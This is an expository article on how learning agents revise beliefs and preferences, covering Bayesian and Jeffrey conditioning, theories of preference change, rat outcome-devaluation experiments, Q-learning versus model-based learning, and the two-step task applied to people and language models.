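# How learning agents revise preferences and beliefs when new evidence arrives

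## What it means to revise a belief or a preference

Decision theorists and computer scientists use "agent" to mean anything that selects among actions, such as a shopper, a rat in a laboratory, or a program that plays chess or answers questions. A learning agent selects differently after receiving new evidence. The change in behavior is usually easy to see, but it can have different causes. A commuter who gives up cycling may have changed her beliefs, having learned that the road is more dangerous than she thought, or her preferences, having stopped enjoying the ride. Someone who only sees her board the bus can't tell which. If the city then builds a protected cycle lane, she has a new reason to return to cycling only if she stopped because of the danger.

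Researchers understand belief change better than preference change. *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, by the computer scientists Lang and van der Torre, describes a huge literature on how beliefs respond to evidence, with some general agreement about the kinds of change involved, and a much sparser one on preferences. The paper suggests that preference change is harder to study because how an agent's preferences respond to news generally depends on what it believes, while a theorist can usually describe how its beliefs respond without asking what it wants.

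### The parts of a choice

A belief is an agent's estimate of how likely some state of the world is, or how likely an action is to have some result. The agent's beliefs about what states exist and what each action leads to make up its model of the situation. An outcome preference is how much the agent wants a result, regardless of how likely it is. Decision theorists write this preference as a number, called a utility. An option ranking is the order in which the agent would choose among the available actions.

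In everyday use, "prefer" covers both intrinsic and extrinsic preferences, which *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes. If someone prefers fish to meat only because she thinks it will lower her cholesterol, her preference is extrinsic, and she would lose it if she stopped believing this. Her wish to be healthy may be intrinsic, meaning that it doesn't depend on any further consideration.

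The standard theory of rational choice combines beliefs and outcome preferences in one formula, the expected utility of an action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. An agent that follows the theory takes the action with the highest sum. Its ranking of actions can therefore change when the probabilities change, when the utilities change, or when both do.

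For the probabilities there is a standard rule of revision, Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In Bayes' rule, P(H) is the agent's probability for a hypothesis H before the evidence E arrives, P(E | H) is how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(H | E) is the probability the agent should assign to the hypothesis afterwards. The rule contains no utilities, so it doesn't specify how preferences should change with experience.

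For an artificial learner, or agent, a reward is a number it receives after acting, from its environment or from the people who train it. The return is the total reward that follows an action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each situation. In model-free learning, the agent keeps a learned score for each action, called a cached value, and raises or lowers it as returns come in. The cached value does not record why the action scored as it did, and the agent never works out what its actions lead to. In model-based learning, the agent learns what its actions lead to and then computes which action is best.

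A neural network stores what it learns in a large set of numbers called weights, and a weight update is a change to those numbers during training. A language model, a network that produces text, can also behave differently because of something in its prompt while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. Both terms describe only where a change happens, so a weight update might alter a belief, an outcome preference or a cached value. Reward is also distinct from an outcome preference. It is a signal that shapes the agent, and the agent may end up pursuing something other than what earned the reward.

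### One bad crossing

Suppose a traveller can cross an estuary by ferry or drive round by a bridge. A calm ferry trip is worth 10 to her, a stormy one 0, and the bridge 6 in any weather. She puts the chance of a storm at 0.2, so she scores the ferry at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and takes it. The crossing is dreadful, and afterwards she scores the ferry at only 4 and drives instead. Her score could have fallen for three different reasons.

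Bea has changed a belief. She now puts the chance of a storm at 0.6, which leaves a 0.4 chance of no storm, and 0.4 × 10 = 4. Bayes' rule can produce a change this large from a single crossing. Suppose she first gave a probability of 1/3 to a rough season, in which six crossings in ten meet a storm, and 2/3 to a settled season, in which none do. Her overall probability of a storm was then 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2. A single storm rules out the settled season, so P(rough | storm) = 0.6 × 1/3 ÷ 0.2 = 1, and her probability of a storm on the next crossing rises to 0.6.

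Tess has changed an outcome preference. She still thinks four crossings in five are calm, but a calm crossing is now worth only 5 to her, and 0.8 × 5 = 4.

Cass keeps a score of 8 for the ferry and 6 for the bridge. She has no beliefs about storms and no view on what calm is worth. The bad crossing gave a return of 0, so she moves the ferry's score halfway towards 0: 8 + 0.5 × (0 − 8) = 4.

All three now rank the bridge above the ferry, by the same margin. An observer can tell them apart only by changing something about the ferry and seeing which of them return to it. Two changes are enough: a trustworthy forecast that the crossing is certain to be calm, and a prize worth 5 for making a calm crossing.

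| Traveller | Ferry after the bad crossing | With a forecast of certain calm | With a prize of 5 for a calm crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea (storm chance now 0.6) | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 |
| Tess (calm trip now worth 5) | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Cass (cached value now 4) | 4 | 4 | 4, until she has collected the prize |

The bridge still scores 6, so the forecast brings back only Bea, by removing what kept her away. Tess gains a little from the forecast, but she still values the bridge more than even a guaranteed calm crossing. Cass's scores include nothing that a forecast could change.

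The prize brings Tess back to the ferry, because she always thought calm likely and now has something to gain from it. For Bea, the ferry and the bridge now score the same, so her choice is uninformative. A prize of 4 would be more informative, since Bea would score the ferry at 5.6 and keep driving, while Tess would score it at 7.2 and sail. Cass does not respond to the offer until she has experienced the prize. She might take the ferry because the bridge closes for a day, or because her policy includes trying an option at random now and then. If the sea is calm on that trip, her return is 15, her score for the ferry rises to 4 + 0.5 × (15 − 4) = 9.5, and she takes it from then on.

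These tests rest on assumptions that are harder to satisfy in a laboratory than on paper. The travellers have to believe the forecast, and the prize has to add to the value of a calm trip without changing how they feel about the trip itself. The forecast also has to be new to Cass. If she had already made many crossings after calm forecasts, she could have a separate score for "ferry, calm forecast" and would return to the ferry just as Bea does, without knowing why it was the better choice. A test can distinguish a model of the situation from a long list of scores only if the cue or prize is new to the agent.

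A storm at sea can also change more than one attitude at once, so a real traveller might come off the ferry partly like Bea and partly like Tess. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, points out that Bayesian updating covers only the rational effects of learning something, meaning what follows from the new fact together with the agent's existing beliefs. Somebody who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it learns the same fact as somebody who hears about it by telephone, but standing on the snake may well change other attitudes too.

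### How much new information can explain

Many changes that people report as changes of preference look like Bea's on closer inspection. Lang and van der Torre give the case of a diner who wants to eat the sushi on her plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants it. Throughout, she ranks eating fresh fish first, abstaining second whether the fish is fresh or old, and eating old fish last. The news changes which of these four states she finds plausible. She first thinks that if she eats, she will most likely be eating fresh fish, which she prefers to abstaining. Once she thinks she would most likely be eating old fish, she prefers to abstain, so her ranking of the two options reverses even though her ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

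Lang and van der Torre say that whether her preferences changed depends partly on the vocabulary used to describe them. Her ranking of states stays the same if the description includes freshness, but reverses if it includes only eating and not eating. Similarly, in the estuary example, an observer who records only "went by ferry" or "went by bridge" can describe what happened to Bea only as a change of taste.

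Lang and van der Torre also show that if an agent learns something it already took to be the normal case, its preferences between options should stay the same. They can prove this only under conditions on how the agent revises its ordering of plausible states, for instance that unsurprising news leaves the ordering unchanged. The result could serve as a rough diagnostic, because where the conditions hold, a preference reversal after unsurprising news needs some explanation other than belief revision. The diagnostic does not carry over directly to agents with numerical probabilities, since even expected news can change a close decision for them.

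Bradley's 2007 article uses a version of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent assigns a numerical probability and desirability to any proposition, whether about actions, states or results. If the agent learns for certain that A is true, and learns nothing else, her new probabilities should be her old probabilities conditional on A. Her new desirability for any prospect X should be her old desirability for A and X together, minus her old desirability for A (with the desirability of a logical truth set at zero). In Bradley's example, a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. When she learns the menu by telephone, she adopts the preference she already held conditional on that menu.

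Evidence is often less tidy than a telephone call. For uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a grey sky, Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. The agent's probabilities shift over a set of alternatives A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and everything else follows:

q(B) = Σ p(B | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

Jeffrey conditioning is right only if the evidence leaves the old conditional probabilities, p(B | Aᵢ), unchanged. Sometimes evidence changes these and leaves the probabilities of the Aᵢ unchanged. Bradley, for example, once heard that a magpie with young in the nest may dive-bomb an intruder. This raised his probability of an attack given young in the nest, but gave him no reason to revise his estimate of how many magpies have young. He calls the rule for such cases Adams conditioning. An agent who updates this way changes its view of what leads to what, but not its view of which situation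 it is in.

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, discusses a thesis associated with the economist Gary Becker. It holds that economists have a general framework for explaining behaviour if they assume that people maximise expected utility, relative to tastes that are fixed and the same for everyone. On this view, when somebody seems to have changed her tastes, economists should look for a change in something else, most obviously her information.

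Bradley compares three models of preference revision, each of which allows more to change than the last. In the classical conditioning model, only the agent's information changes, while her fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. Bea fits this model because she had her views about rough and settled seasons from the start and learned from the storm only which season it was. In the Jeffrey conditioning model, the agent's prior beliefs can change as well. This would suit a traveller who came to think rough seasons were more common than she had supposed, without having met or heard of a storm. In the generalised conditioning model, as *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* defines it, fundamental desires can change too, and Tess's case requires this. Cass fits none of the three models, because each assumes an agent who already has probabilities and desires to revise.

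A defender of Becker's thesis could reply that "a calm crossing" is too coarse an outcome. Tess may still want what she always wanted, a crossing with an easy mind, which is worth 10 to her. But she may have learned from the storm that she now has an even chance of spending any crossing, however calm, in dread, which is worth 0. A calm crossing is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and Tess, like Bea, has changed a belief, in her case about her own nerves. Becker and his fellow economist George Stigler explained fashion similarly. On their account, people want social distinction, and a style of jacket goes out of fashion when it no longer provides any.

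In this form the proposal is testable. If somebody convinces Tess that she will feel at ease on board, her score for the ferry should return to 0.8 × 10 = 8 and she should sail. If she is convinced and still drives, a defender of the thesis can divide the outcome again, separating calm, easy crossings that are interesting from those that are dull, and add a new belief about dullness. There is no logical limit to this, but each division assumes another belief that nobody has measured. After a few divisions, the account of Tess's tastes stays simple only because the account of her beliefs has become very complicated. At that point it seems simpler to accept that she no longer likes ferries as much. The thesis is more useful as advice to look for a change of information before concluding that someone's tastes have changed than as a claim about every case.

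### Changes that do not start from information

One reply to Becker is to model changes of preference directly, without asking what beliefs lie behind them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson did this in the 1990s. His theory has the same structure as theories of belief revision, in that an agent who acquires a new preference adjusts its other preferences to fit, changing as little as possible. Hansson also treats cases in which an alternative joins or leaves the set under consideration. Lang and van der Torre borrow his example of a person who grows tired of her favourite brand of mustard and starts to like another better, though she has learned nothing about either mustard that anyone would naturally call information.

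Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, show what the adjustment involves. (AGM stands for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, the founders of the theory of belief revision.) Their central example, put in terms of the estuary, is a traveller who ranks the ferry above the bridge and the bridge above the coach, then comes to rank the coach above the ferry. If she keeps both old comparisons, her ranking is circular, with ferry over bridge, bridge over coach and coach over ferry, so she must drop at least one of them. If she holds "ferry over bridge" more firmly than "bridge over coach", she ends with coach, ferry, bridge; if the reverse, she ends with bridge, coach, ferry. If she holds them equally firmly, she drops both, and the bridge has no settled place. Haret and Wallner derive this behaviour from a ranking of the comparisons themselves, and they prove that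 any revision satisfying their rationality conditions works as if guided by such a ranking.

Their theory deliberately leaves out the source of the new preference, which makes it general but limits what it can explain. If Bea ranks the ferry lower because she expects storms, she should also rank her plan to go sailing on Sunday lower, but if Tess has simply gone off ferries, her sailing plans may not change. A theory that works only with rankings and minimal change treats the two women alike. Cadilhac and colleagues similarly object that Hansson's theory does not model how beliefs and preferences interact, so it cannot handle the ordinary case in which an agent re-ranks its options because it has learned something.

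Cadilhac and colleagues claim that the standard picture does not account for two kinds of preference change. One involves possibilities that the agent never foresaw. A woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. One day she tastes a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and discovers that she likes turmeric. She finds that it goes well with soup and badly with fish, and she now ranks turmeric soup above any fish dish. Bayes' rule has trouble with this case because it redistributes probability among possibilities that the agent has already listed, and before that meal she had no probability or utility for "soup with turmeric".

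Whether her outcome preferences changed is less clear than Cadilhac and colleagues suggest. They grant that one can describe the discovery as a change of belief, though of a kind that the usual decision models cannot represent. She still prefers fish to soup without turmeric, so her ranking of the outcomes she already knew has not changed. She has lost the generalisation "fish over soup", which held while she knew of fewer soups. The example is strong evidence that an agent's model of a situation can grow and that the agent then needs a source of new outcome preferences, but it is weaker evidence that old preferences reverse.

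Their other case bears more directly on Becker. A smoker likes smoking, but she also wants a healthy life without friends who nag her. She believes that she cannot have both and decides that the peaceful life matters more. She still craves cigarettes, and would smoke if she could not have the peaceful life anyway. After months without smoking, the craving turns into aversion, and she would refuse a cigarette whatever else was true. Cadilhac and colleagues hold that this last step involves no deliberation, discovery or change of belief, and they suggest that a change of habit causes it. A follower of Becker could answer that she spent those months learning what life without cigarettes is like. Cadilhac and colleagues stipulate that she learned nothing relevant, so their case establishes that such a change is conceivable, but whether real ex-smokers change in this way is an empirical matter.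 Still, the body clearly changes what people want in ways that don't depend on evidence. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, the philosopher Spohn mentions hunger, which comes and goes several times a day because of food and digestion.

Spohn's own criticism concerns agents who foresee a change in their preferences and have to decide what to do about it, as Ulysses did before he reached the sirens. He accepts that expected utility and the rules of probability deal well with preferences that change because beliefs do. Economists model a problem like Ulysses's as a tree that shows the options, probabilities and utilities the person will have at each point where she must choose. A rule is then used to work out what she should do now. Spohn calls these trees global decision models. He argues that no rule can be right for all of them, because two situations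 can have the same tree but require different choices.

One of Spohn's pairs of stories concerns belief. In the first, a patient has an even chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 to him if he has it and −2 if he does not; going without is worth −10 if he has it and 2 if he does not. If he remains uncertain, he should take the treatment, since its expected utility is 0 and that of going without is −4. A cheap test has a quarter chance of proving him ill, a quarter chance of proving him healthy, and an even chance of being inconclusive. He should obviously take the test, which raises his expected utility to 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. In the second story, a man with a train to catch knows that it leaves at either eight or eleven. If he does not write both times down, he may forget one overnight and wake up convinced of the other. Spohn gives this story the same decision tree,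 yet here the man should plainly write down both times to prevent the change in his beliefs.

The pairing is flawed because the tree assigns zero probability to ending up convinced of something false. That suits a reliable medical test, but the whole danger for the forgetful traveller is that he will wake up sure the train leaves at eleven when it leaves at eight. Assigning that danger its proper probability makes the two trees differ.

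Spohn's other pair concerns outcome preferences and avoids the problem. In one story, a man sees a €3,000 holiday in a glossy brochure one evening and wants it. He can resolve to book it in the morning, or he can sleep on it, with an even chance that the attraction will have gone. In the other, he is about to walk down a street of persistent hawkers whose goods he considers worthless. He can resolve to ignore them, or he can listen, with an even chance that they will talk him into wanting something. In both stories he can either commit to his present preference or expose it to a possible reversal, and the numbers match. Yet many people would sleep on the holiday and ignore the hawkers. Spohn thinks the decision trees omit whether the later self will be in a better position to judge, as after sleeping on a purchase, or a worse one, as under pressure from a salesman. He does not claim that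 this is an objective matter, and he leaves open how a formal theory should include it.

His examples are consistent with Bradley's three models, which describe how preferences do or should change, and with Spohn's trees, which concern what to do when one expects preferences to change. But they show that a full list of an agent's probabilities and utilities before and after a change can omit whether the change was an improvement, which the agent itself would care about.

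### What choices leave open

In the ferry example, we were told each traveller's beliefs and preferences, but a real observer must infer them from behaviour alone. With the worth of a stormy crossing fixed at 0, the ferry's score is the probability of calm multiplied by the worth of a calm trip. A score of 4 could come from a probability of 0.4 and a worth of 10, from 0.5 and 8, from 0.8 and 5, or from any other pair with the same product. The observer does not know the score either, since a single trip over the bridge shows only that it is no higher than 6. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit more than one set of values for the quantities the observer wants to know.

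More varied choices narrow the range. Suppose the observer makes the bridge gradually less attractive, say by raising the toll, and notes when each traveller switches to the ferry. Bea switches when the bridge falls below 4, or below 10 if the forecast is certain calm. Dividing 4 by 10 gives her probability of calm, 0.4. Tess switches at 4 without the forecast and at 5 with it, which gives 0.8. Cass switches at 4 both times, which gives 1, so the method wrongly represents her as certain of calm seas and valuing them at only 4. A traveller like that would score the ferry at 9 as soon as she heard of the prize, but Cass would not react.

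Could an observer who saw enough choices always recover the beliefs and preferences behind them? In Jeffrey's decision theory the answer is no. Even an agent's complete ranking of every prospect may fit several pairs of probabilities and desirabilities. Take an agent with probability p(x) and desirability v(x) for each fully specified possibility x, and set the zero of desirability so that p(x) × v(x) sums to 0 over all of them. Pick a small number c and define a second agent by

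p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + c × v(x)) and v′(x) = v(x) / (1 + c × v(x))

The new probabilities still sum to 1, and p′(x) × v′(x) equals p(x) × v(x) for every x. So any prospect X, however complex, has the new desirability v(X) / (1 + c × v(X)), which increases with v(X). The two agents therefore rank all prospects in the same order. If c is 1/16, for example, the first agent might give a storm a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of −8, and calm a probability of 0.8 and a desirability of 2. The second agent then considers a storm half as likely and twice as bad, with a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of −16, and gives calm a probability of 0.9 and a desirability of about 1.8.

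The construction works only if 1 + c × v(x) is above zero for every possibility, so it fails for an agent whose desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. In his 2007 article, Bradley assumes that the agent's preferences are unbounded in this sense, which makes the probabilities unique. He does so to avoid what he calls a needless complication, which is fair for his purposes. But the assumption is a substantial one for anyone inferring another agent's preferences from its behaviour, because no finite record of choices could confirm that there is no limit to how good or bad things can get for that agent. To tell the twins apart, an observer would need evidence other than their choices, such as what they say about the chance of a storm, or an examination of the internal process that produces their choices.

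## Animals and algorithms that keep working for a devalued reward

Rats can't say what they expect from a lever, so an experimenter has to change something that only an animal with a model of the situation would respond to, as in the test that distinguished the three ferry travellers. For most of the twentieth century, the leading theories followed the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that a reward strengthens the connection between a stimulus and the response the animal has just made to it (Nelson, 2006, *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*). An animal that learned only in this way would have something like cached values, without knowing which rewards they came from. Edward Tolman held that animals also learn what their actions lead to, and some of his best evidence came from mazes.

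### Learning a maze before it matters

In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik put rats through a maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, a second never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day the third group did as well as the first, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and a textbook account by Ormrod (2008) reports that it later did better than the first. One meal could hardly have taught these rats the route, so they must have learned much of it while the goal box was empty, which psychologists call latent learning.

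The meal on day 11 changed what the rats believed, because they now expected food in the goal box. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which the experimenters instead changed what the rats wanted. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but when they came back hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place.

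In Ormrod's account, however, the rats without food improved somewhat during the first ten days, so reaching the goal box may have had some value for them, perhaps because it got them out of the maze. They could have built up weak cached values for the correct turns. A theory that relies on these values would still have to explain how one meal strengthened the whole chain of turns at once.

### Making the food unpleasant

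Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used outcome devaluation, a procedure that makes a reward less attractive after an animal has learned to work for it. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food the lever had produced, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever in an extinction test, in which pressing produced no food.

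In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less. Rats in both groups had acquired a food aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Pressing produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that it now brought bad food. They had to combine their separately learned knowledge that the lever produced this food and that this food was now repellent. When pressing produced food again in a later test, the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

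These rats had earned about 100 rewards each. Adams suspected that longer practice would make a difference, and in an experiment published in 1982 he let rats earn either 100 or 500 rewards, one for every press. He then gave half of them an aversion to the food by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Nelson reports that in the extinction test, the averse rats pressed less than the others after earning 100 rewards but just as much after earning 500. Once pressing produced the food again, all the averse rats pressed less than the controls, so the aversion had taken hold in the overtrained rats too.

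It is less clear which part of the extra training matters. Adams had some rats make about 500 lever presses for only 100 rewards. They remained sensitive to devaluation if they trained over two days but not if they trained over ten. In another experiment, rats earned 50 rewards by pressing, then received hundreds of free ones with the lever withdrawn, and finally earned about 50 more by pressing. These rats did not respond to devaluation, but rats that earned about 100 rewards without the free food did. Exposure to the food seems to contribute to the insensitivity, which one would not expect if repetition alone caused it.

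In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions and more than one reward, and found no loss of sensitivity to devaluation. The usual reply, which Nelson attributes to Dickinson and his co-workers, is that animals trained this way keep noticing that their actions affect their rewards. Even when overtraining does produce insensitivity, what the animals learned earlier seems to survive. When Coutureau and Killcross switched off the infralimbic region of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats' lever pressing again depended on the food's value.

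Rats that work less for sucrose after a bout of sickness may believe that it will make them ill, or they may simply dislike it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, compare the two accounts. If the rat has learned that sucrose predicts illness, a single pairing should be enough to reduce pressing. If the rat has come to dislike sucrose, it may need to taste it again to discover this before it presses less. In earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, only rats that had tasted the sucrose again pressed less, but Rescorla found an effect without the second tasting.

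The 2005 experiments suggest why the findings differ. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, a lever press and a chain pull, to get sucrose. After a single illness, they immediately performed the action nearest the sucrose less, but they performed the earlier action less only if they had tasted the sucrose again. A rat that keeps pressing after one illness may therefore be acting on a model with an out-of-date value for sucrose. Persistence is better evidence of a habit when the rats have had several chances to taste the food and refuse it.

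### Two ways to score a lever press

Q-learning, the best-known model-free algorithm, shows how an agent could behave like Adams's overtrained rats. It keeps a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and corrects the score after every step:

δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × δ

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest score for any action there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error δ is the gap between how well the step turned out and the action's previous score. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the learner closes.

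Suppose a learner in a box can press a lever or rest. Resting is worth 2. Pressing earns no reward but delivers a pellet, which the learner can eat for a reward of 10 or leave for 0. The learning rate α is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 1, and the scores for pressing and eating start at 0. The first time the learner presses and eats, its score for eating rises to 5, but its score for pressing stays at 0 because eating still scored 0 when it pressed. The second time, pressing rises to 2.5 and eating to 7.5. With enough practice, both scores approach 10.

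Value therefore spreads backwards from the food by one step per successful run. In a maze with ten turnings, a Q-learner that has never found food needs ten successful runs before its score for the first turning changes, whereas Tolman and Honzik's rats needed only one meal to adjust their behaviour. Some model-free methods credit every recent step at once, but they also credit any wrong turnings on the way.

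A model-based learner stores the parts separately. From experience it estimates T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′, and R(s, a), the immediate reward. It computes a score only when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The learner works backwards from the end of the chain, so it values pressing at 0 + 1 × 10 = 10, the same as the trained Q-learner does.

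We now remove the lever and give each learner two free pellets that make it ill, for a reward of −10 each time. Both learners lower their estimate for eating from 10 to 0 and then to −5. Both would now leave a pellet placed in front of them. The planner recomputes the score for pressing as 1 × 0 = 0, which is less than 2, so it rests when the lever returns. The Q-learner's score for pressing is still 10, because the update rule changes only the score of the action just taken, and it has not pressed the lever since.

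In the extinction test, the Q-learner finds an empty tray, worth 0, each time it presses, and lowers its score for pressing to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and then rests. A Q-learner that was never ill has the same scores, so experimenters compare groups instead of asking whether an animal eventually stops. The table gives the score for pressing at each stage, assuming the planner halves its probability of a pellet each time it finds the tray empty.

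| Learner | After training | After the free pellets | After three presses that bring nothing | After three presses that bring pellets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, ill after pellets | 10 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Q-learner, never ill | 10 | 10 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Planner, ill after pellets | 10 | 0 | does not press | does not press |
| Planner, never ill | 10 | 10 | 1.25 | 10 |

The two Q-learners behave differently only once pressing brings pellets again. Adams's overtrained rats showed this pattern, and so did the rats in a more recent experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, where devaluation did not affect pressing until the pellets returned. The Q-learner that was ill has already experienced the bad pellet, but it has no stored link from the lever to the pellet. Its score for pressing can fall only after it presses and gets the pellet again.

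### Storing where actions lead, but not how

An algorithm can also pass the devaluation test without a full model. The successor representation stores, for each action, how many visits to each later situation the learner expects to follow, with distant visits counting for less. It keeps a separate estimate of what each situation is worth. Writing M(s, a, s′) for the expected visits and R(s′) for the worth, the score is

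Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′)

The learner corrects M with a prediction error, as in Q-learning, but the error is in predicted visits. In the lever box, M predicts one eaten pellet for each press. When the worth of eating drops from 10 to −5, the score for pressing also drops to −5, and the learner stops pressing without having to try the lever again.

The successor representation does worse when the route changes. Suppose a lever leads to a left-hand tray holding a pellet worth 10, and a chain leads to a right-hand tray holding sugar water worth 4. The experimenters swap the contents, then place the learner directly in front of each tray so it can learn what is there now. A planner connects the lever to the left-hand tray and that tray to sugar water, so it pulls the chain. The successor representation still links the lever to the pellet and the chain to the sugar water. Like the Q-learner,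 it keeps choosing the lever until it has gone all the way from the lever to the tray's contents again.

This learner updates its preference for an outcome at once, but not its belief about a later step. Momennejad (2017) reports evidence of the same difference in two behavioural studies of people. An animal that stops working for a devalued food may therefore know what its action leads to without knowing the steps in between.

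### A small devaluation on every trial

Devaluing a food is a one-off event, which makes it hard to measure how much planning and cached values each contribute. The two-step task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) changes the value of outcomes gradually throughout the experiment. Seventeen people each made 201 pairs of choices. They first chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters. Each option led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other option's screen 30% of the time. On the screen they reached, they chose between two more options, each of which might pay money. The 70% and 30% probabilities stayed fixed, but the chances of payment drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

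The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose the left option leads to green 70% of the time and yellow 30% of the time, the right option does the reverse, and everything scores 0.5 so far. A participant chooses left, makes the rare transition to yellow, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, her score for the winning yellow option rises to 0.75. If she plans, left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so she switches to right. If she only caches the final reward, left rises to 0.75 and right stays at 0.5, so she chooses left again.

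| Previous trial | Tendency with cached values | Tendency with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat the first choice | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, and the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The reward effect was positive in 14 of the 17 participants and the interaction in 10. To estimate the proportions, the researchers fitted a hybrid in which both algorithms run in parallel and a weight w mixes their scores:

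Q(a) = w × Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) × Q_cached(a)

The median weight was 39% on the planned scores and 61% on the cached ones. Researchers had associated activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with model-free prediction errors, but brain scans here showed that it reflected both kinds of score, in proportions that matched each person's choices. This complicates the idea that the two learners are separate. The mixture in behaviour is easy to reproduce. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, from 2025, again reports an intermediate average weight, 0.63.

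### Mistaken models and missing habits

A mixture can fit the data even if people do not run two algorithms. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people who received more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. In a preliminary report, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) describe instructions that used a story about magic carpets or spaceships to explain the rare transitions. They argue that people without such help often plan with a wrong model of the task, and that the standard analysis can misclassify them as using both algorithms.

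A participant might treat every rare transition as a sign that the options have swapped destinations. If she chooses left, lands on yellow and wins, she now believes that left leads to yellow, so she chooses left again. She has planned, but cached values would produce the same choice. If she thinks this way on some trials and remembers the 70% on others, her data will look like a mixture of planning and cached values. Better instructions would change her choices by correcting her beliefs about the machine, but they would not change a cached value.

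The opposite mistake is also possible. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) show that after small changes to the design, purely model-free agents can produce the interaction that researchers usually take as a sign of planning. People may also know the task's structure without using it, as Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) indicate in their title, *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*. The weight w is best read as a description of choices, since quite different mental processes can produce the same value.

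One early report found that overtraining made human participants insensitive to devaluation, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to induce habits experimentally and failed each time. Other groups also found no effect of extra training, and some proposed that people form habits so fast that the habits are already at full strength after brief training. *The evaluation of devaluation*, a 2026 article, offers the simpler explanation that the procedures did not devalue the outcome properly. Participants who still want a snack, or are unsure what the task is for, have a reason to keep responding. The article's experiment used money instead of food and again found no effect of training length.

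Testing an agent's beliefs about its action, instead of the value it places on the outcome, has not solved the problem. In a contingency-degradation test, responding starts to prevent the reward, so an agent with an accurate model should stop. Nelson describes rats that kept responding after extended training, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, could not detect habits in people with this test.

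Among the positive results, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training did reduce participants' sensitivity to devaluation. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who relied more on model-free learning were the ones who stayed goal-directed. If that finding holds up, the cached values of the two-step task and the habits of the devaluation test are different things in people, contrary to what one would expect from the algorithms above. For now, the evidence for overtrained habits is much stronger in rats than in humans.

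### The same questions for language models

Researchers have also given the two-step task to language models, though often to learn about people. Centaur is a language model further trained on records of human choices in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the idea that its performance on the two-step task reveals a human-like mechanism. According to the paper, any agent that performs the task needs a way to learn gradually from feedback, a way to evaluate its first choice using the transition structure, and a memory that lasts from that choice to the outcome. Making human-like choices doesn't establish that Centaur works this way. Its training data already reflect the human mixture of caching and planning, so it could reproduce that pattern of choices without doing either.

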